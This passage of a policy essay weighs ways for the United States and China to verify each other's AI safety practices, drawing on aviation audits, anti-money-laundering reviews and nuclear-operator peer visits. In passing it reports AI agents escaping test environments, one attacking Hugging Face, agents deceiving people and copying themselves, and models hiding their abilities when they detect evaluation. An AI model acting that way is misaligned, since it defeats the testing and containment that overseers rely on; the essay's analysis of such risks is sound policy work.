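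Beijing can accept inspectors employed by the American side when refusal would cost Chinese companies something they want. It also limited what the inspectors could find. In the month of the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI company can't keep its secrets from inspectors so easily, because its main secret is the model that an evaluator needs to examine.

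Chinese secrecy law would deter the employees as well. In 2023, China extended its anti-espionage law to any documents or data that bear on national security. A few months earlier, police had raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory would hesitate to tell a foreigner that a model had escaped its test environment, particularly if the army used the same model. A Chinese version of OpenAI's list of approved employees might include only people who had rehearsed their answers.

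American laboratories would hardly be more welcoming to evaluators whom Beijing trusted. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California counts as an export to China. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, the version of Fable without its strictest safeguards, and that Washington now restricts the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. METR and Apollo look independent to Washington or London, but Beijing might see them as Western groups whose host countries want to keep China behind.

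Laboratories could admit evaluators from a third country such as Singapore, which has working ties with both the United States and China. Alternatively, each country could use its own evaluators under matching publication rules, so that foreign readers learn as much from one country's reports as from the other's. Neither side would then need to admit foreign evaluators, but Washington would have to accept that Chinese reports might be incomplete, as it already does with everything else it reads about Chinese laboratories.

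### Parallel measures

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, favour "parallel" discussions and actions over matching rules, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would tell the other how it tests models and reduces specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each would then act for its own reasons, without making its safety work conditional on a concession. The talks would exclude export controls and China's open models.

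Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. On their reading, the two leaders negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because both already wanted humans to make the decision. They also say both sides should send technical experts to talks, because in Geneva the American specialists met Chinese political and foreign policy officials and the discussion drifted into trade.

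American and Chinese companies have taken some of the same steps on safety without an agreement between their governments. Companies from both countries signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, made similar promises at home that December. The commitments were voluntary, and the ones made in China left enforcement to the companies.

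Parallel measures need little verification, because a government gains nothing by pretending to take a precaution that protects itself. The approach fails when a precaution is burdensome. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Exchanging best practice does not resolve that objection. If a safety measure delays a company by six months, its government will want to know whether the rival's companies are accepting the same delay, which requires verification.

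### Certifying the regulator

In 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a design with stronger enforcement. An international organisation would set standards for AI oversight and certify states whose regulators met them, but leave company inspections to each state. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states AI chips. The design draws on international aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies, which already assess how states regulate.

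The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators. Its auditors ask several hundred questions about a state's laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigation. They publish the share of questions the state answers satisfactorily, which has averaged just under 70 per cent worldwide. If they find a danger that the state doesn't fix quickly, they publish a warning. Thailand received one in 2015 because its regulator had not properly checked its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and certified its airlines again, and the agency lifted the warning in 2017.

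The United States had scored about 90 per cent in the audit, but its regulator had left much of the safety checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. This points to a weakness in certification, because the audit assessed whether the United States had a sound system and could reveal little about how closely American officials would read Boeing's paperwork.

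China's record shows how secrecy limits such a scheme. When a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022 with 132 people on board, international rules called for a public report, if possible within a year. In 2025 the Chinese regulator refused a request for its findings, saying publication could endanger national security.

The second model is the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering. Its members review one another. Assessors study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and grade the country on whether it has adopted the group's 40 recommendations and, using 11 measures, on how well its system works. The group may put countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks wary of them.

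China accepted such a review, with assessors led by the International Monetary Fund. The 2019 report rated China compliant or largely compliant with 22 of the 40 recommendations. On the 11 measures of results, China got no top grades, three of the second grade, four of the third and four of the lowest. One of the lowest was for the authorities' ability to find out who really owned a company. China's laws looked a good deal better than their results, and that gap should worry an AI negotiator. Beijing published no angry rejection, and a Chinese central bank official took over the group's presidency that summer.

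States learn to pass these reviews. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about company ownership. Congress responded by passing a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the task force raised the grade in 2024. A year later the Treasury dropped the requirement for American companies. To test actual practice, the researchers Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in about 180 countries. Firms in small tax havens, which reviewers had pressed hardest, asked for proof of identity far more often than firms in the United States.

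A similar test for AI would involve sending the same dangerous requests to every country's models and comparing the answers. No state could prepare for it by rewriting its laws, but it would not cover models that companies keep for internal use.

Certification has another weakness for the United States and China. The penalties work on countries that need access to others' markets, like Thailand. The Financial Action Task Force has never put the United States or China on its grey list, whatever grades they received. Washington already denies China the best chips, so it could not threaten to cut them off, although it could offer to relax the controls if China's regulator qualified. Both countries would also want seats on the certifying body. If that body worked by consensus, as the WTO's committees did when they reviewed China, each country could block a finding against itself.

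### Joint guidelines and shared tests

Two American think tanks suggest that the rivals write some of the standards together. IFP wants the dialogue to produce common guidelines for the automation of AI research that both sides would apply at home. In IFP's version of pacing, policymakers would specify in advance which activities are likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff from those activities to safety work or to wider use of AI. One possible threshold IFP gives is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption standard. IFP leaves open whether the US government should try to influence where the computing power and staff go.

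IFP acknowledges that each side could gain by claiming to manage the risks while pressing on with AI development, so it advises preparing verification measures in the same dialogue. It also suggests putting China's AI safety institute in contact with the network of national institutes that the United States, Britain and others set up in 2024 without China.

The Center for American Progress proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat", as opposed to commercial competition, a distinction taken from the Chinese broadcaster's post. A standing working group would then explore a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" for abilities that could do serious harm. The think tank also wants both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, and thinks the United States might do so even if China did not. American methods could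 then end up in Chinese models that anyone can download.

Testing could begin without access to any laboratory, because Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its model Kimi K3. That model got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. American, British and Chinese testers could each run the same tasks on it and compare results. If the results differed, the testers would learn something about their methods before anyone's reputation depended on the answer.

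Closed models are harder for outsiders to evaluate. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the continuing access that American and British government testers already have to the company's systems. Chinese testers have nothing comparable. In its framework, TC260 complains that companies design the safety mechanisms of closed models alone and that outsiders can't easily audit them. This complaint applies mainly to American companies and is a good argument for outside evaluators.

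Shared tests would not be enough if models can recognise them. TC260 gives the example of models that hid their abilities when they noticed an evaluation, a problem that applies to every country's tests. An evaluator inside the laboratory can look at training data, earlier versions of the model and records of its behaviour in use, all of which are harder for a model to fake than test results.

### The charge of interference

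China objects to foreign demands on its AI rules partly on principle. The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*. The framework also lists other countries' export controls among the inherent risks of AI. In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should play the main role, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

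Washington makes the same objection to rules proposed by others. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The US government is therefore badly placed to call it suspicious when China resists an American standard.

Beijing's complaint is strong when Washington writes the rule alone or mixes it with measures meant to keep China behind. It is much weaker when the subject is something Chinese regulators have already called dangerous. For example, a question about how a Chinese laboratory stops agents from breaking out of tests would concern a risk that TC260 has described in print. China also let the Financial Action Task Force grade its courts, police and banks, as a member subject to the same rules as everyone else.

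Some critics of Beijing worry instead that stronger Chinese regulation would mean stronger repression. The Cyberspace Administration, which would probably police frontier AI, is also the country's censor. OhmyNews notes that the framework lists threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" as risks alongside runaway models. A regulator with more inspectors could use them to enforce ideological controls as well as model safety.

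Turkey passed a law in 2020 that let the interior ministry inspect charities and suspend their leaders, and defended it as a step towards meeting the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering. The task force has since revised its rule on charities to discourage governments from misusing it. Negotiators on AI could limit their requests to specific safety practices, such as how laboratories contain agents during tests, and leave alone the content rules that fill most of China's security assessment. They would then avoid endorsing Chinese censorship, though they couldn't stop Beijing from using new powers for it.

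### Failures that nobody intended

Limits that other states can verify make it easier to catch a government that cheats than domestic reform does, but many dangerous events do not involve cheating. OpenAI did not order its agents to attack Hugging Face, and there was no secret programme behind the attack for a treaty partner to find. The company had tested powerful agents in an environment they could escape. A ceiling on training might have kept the agents weaker, but it would not have fixed the environment.

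Chinese laboratories face similar problems. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or got around restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most were controlled experiments, and Reuters found no case of a Chinese agent escaping to the internet on its own. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that such incidents might not become public. Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, so the absence of known escapes is weak evidence of better containment.

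When a laboratory's practice is weak because its staff don't know better, the problem of trust largely disappears because the laboratory wants the help, as Russian officials did when American money paid for fences around their plutonium. But ignorance is only part of the explanation for weak practice. California accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that is true, the company knew enough to be more careful and chose to move faster, so a shared guideline would not change its behaviour. That would take a regulator with the power to delay a release, which neither country yet has for models in internal use.

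In 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, the companies that run the world's nuclear power plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to correct weak practice. Teams of engineers from other operators, often foreign, spend two or three weeks at a plant, watch the crews at work and tell the managers what they are doing badly. Chinese plants take part. The association keeps its reports confidential, which makes managers more candid but means the reports don't help foreign governments detect cheating.

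AI laboratories could copy the visits, but their hosts and guests would more often be competitors. A French reactor engineer who spends three weeks at a Chinese plant seldom competes with it, whereas an OpenAI engineer who spent three weeks at DeepSeek would go home with ideas worth a great deal of money. The visitors would therefore probably have to come from safety institutes or universities, and at first they might see only how the laboratory contains its AI agents.
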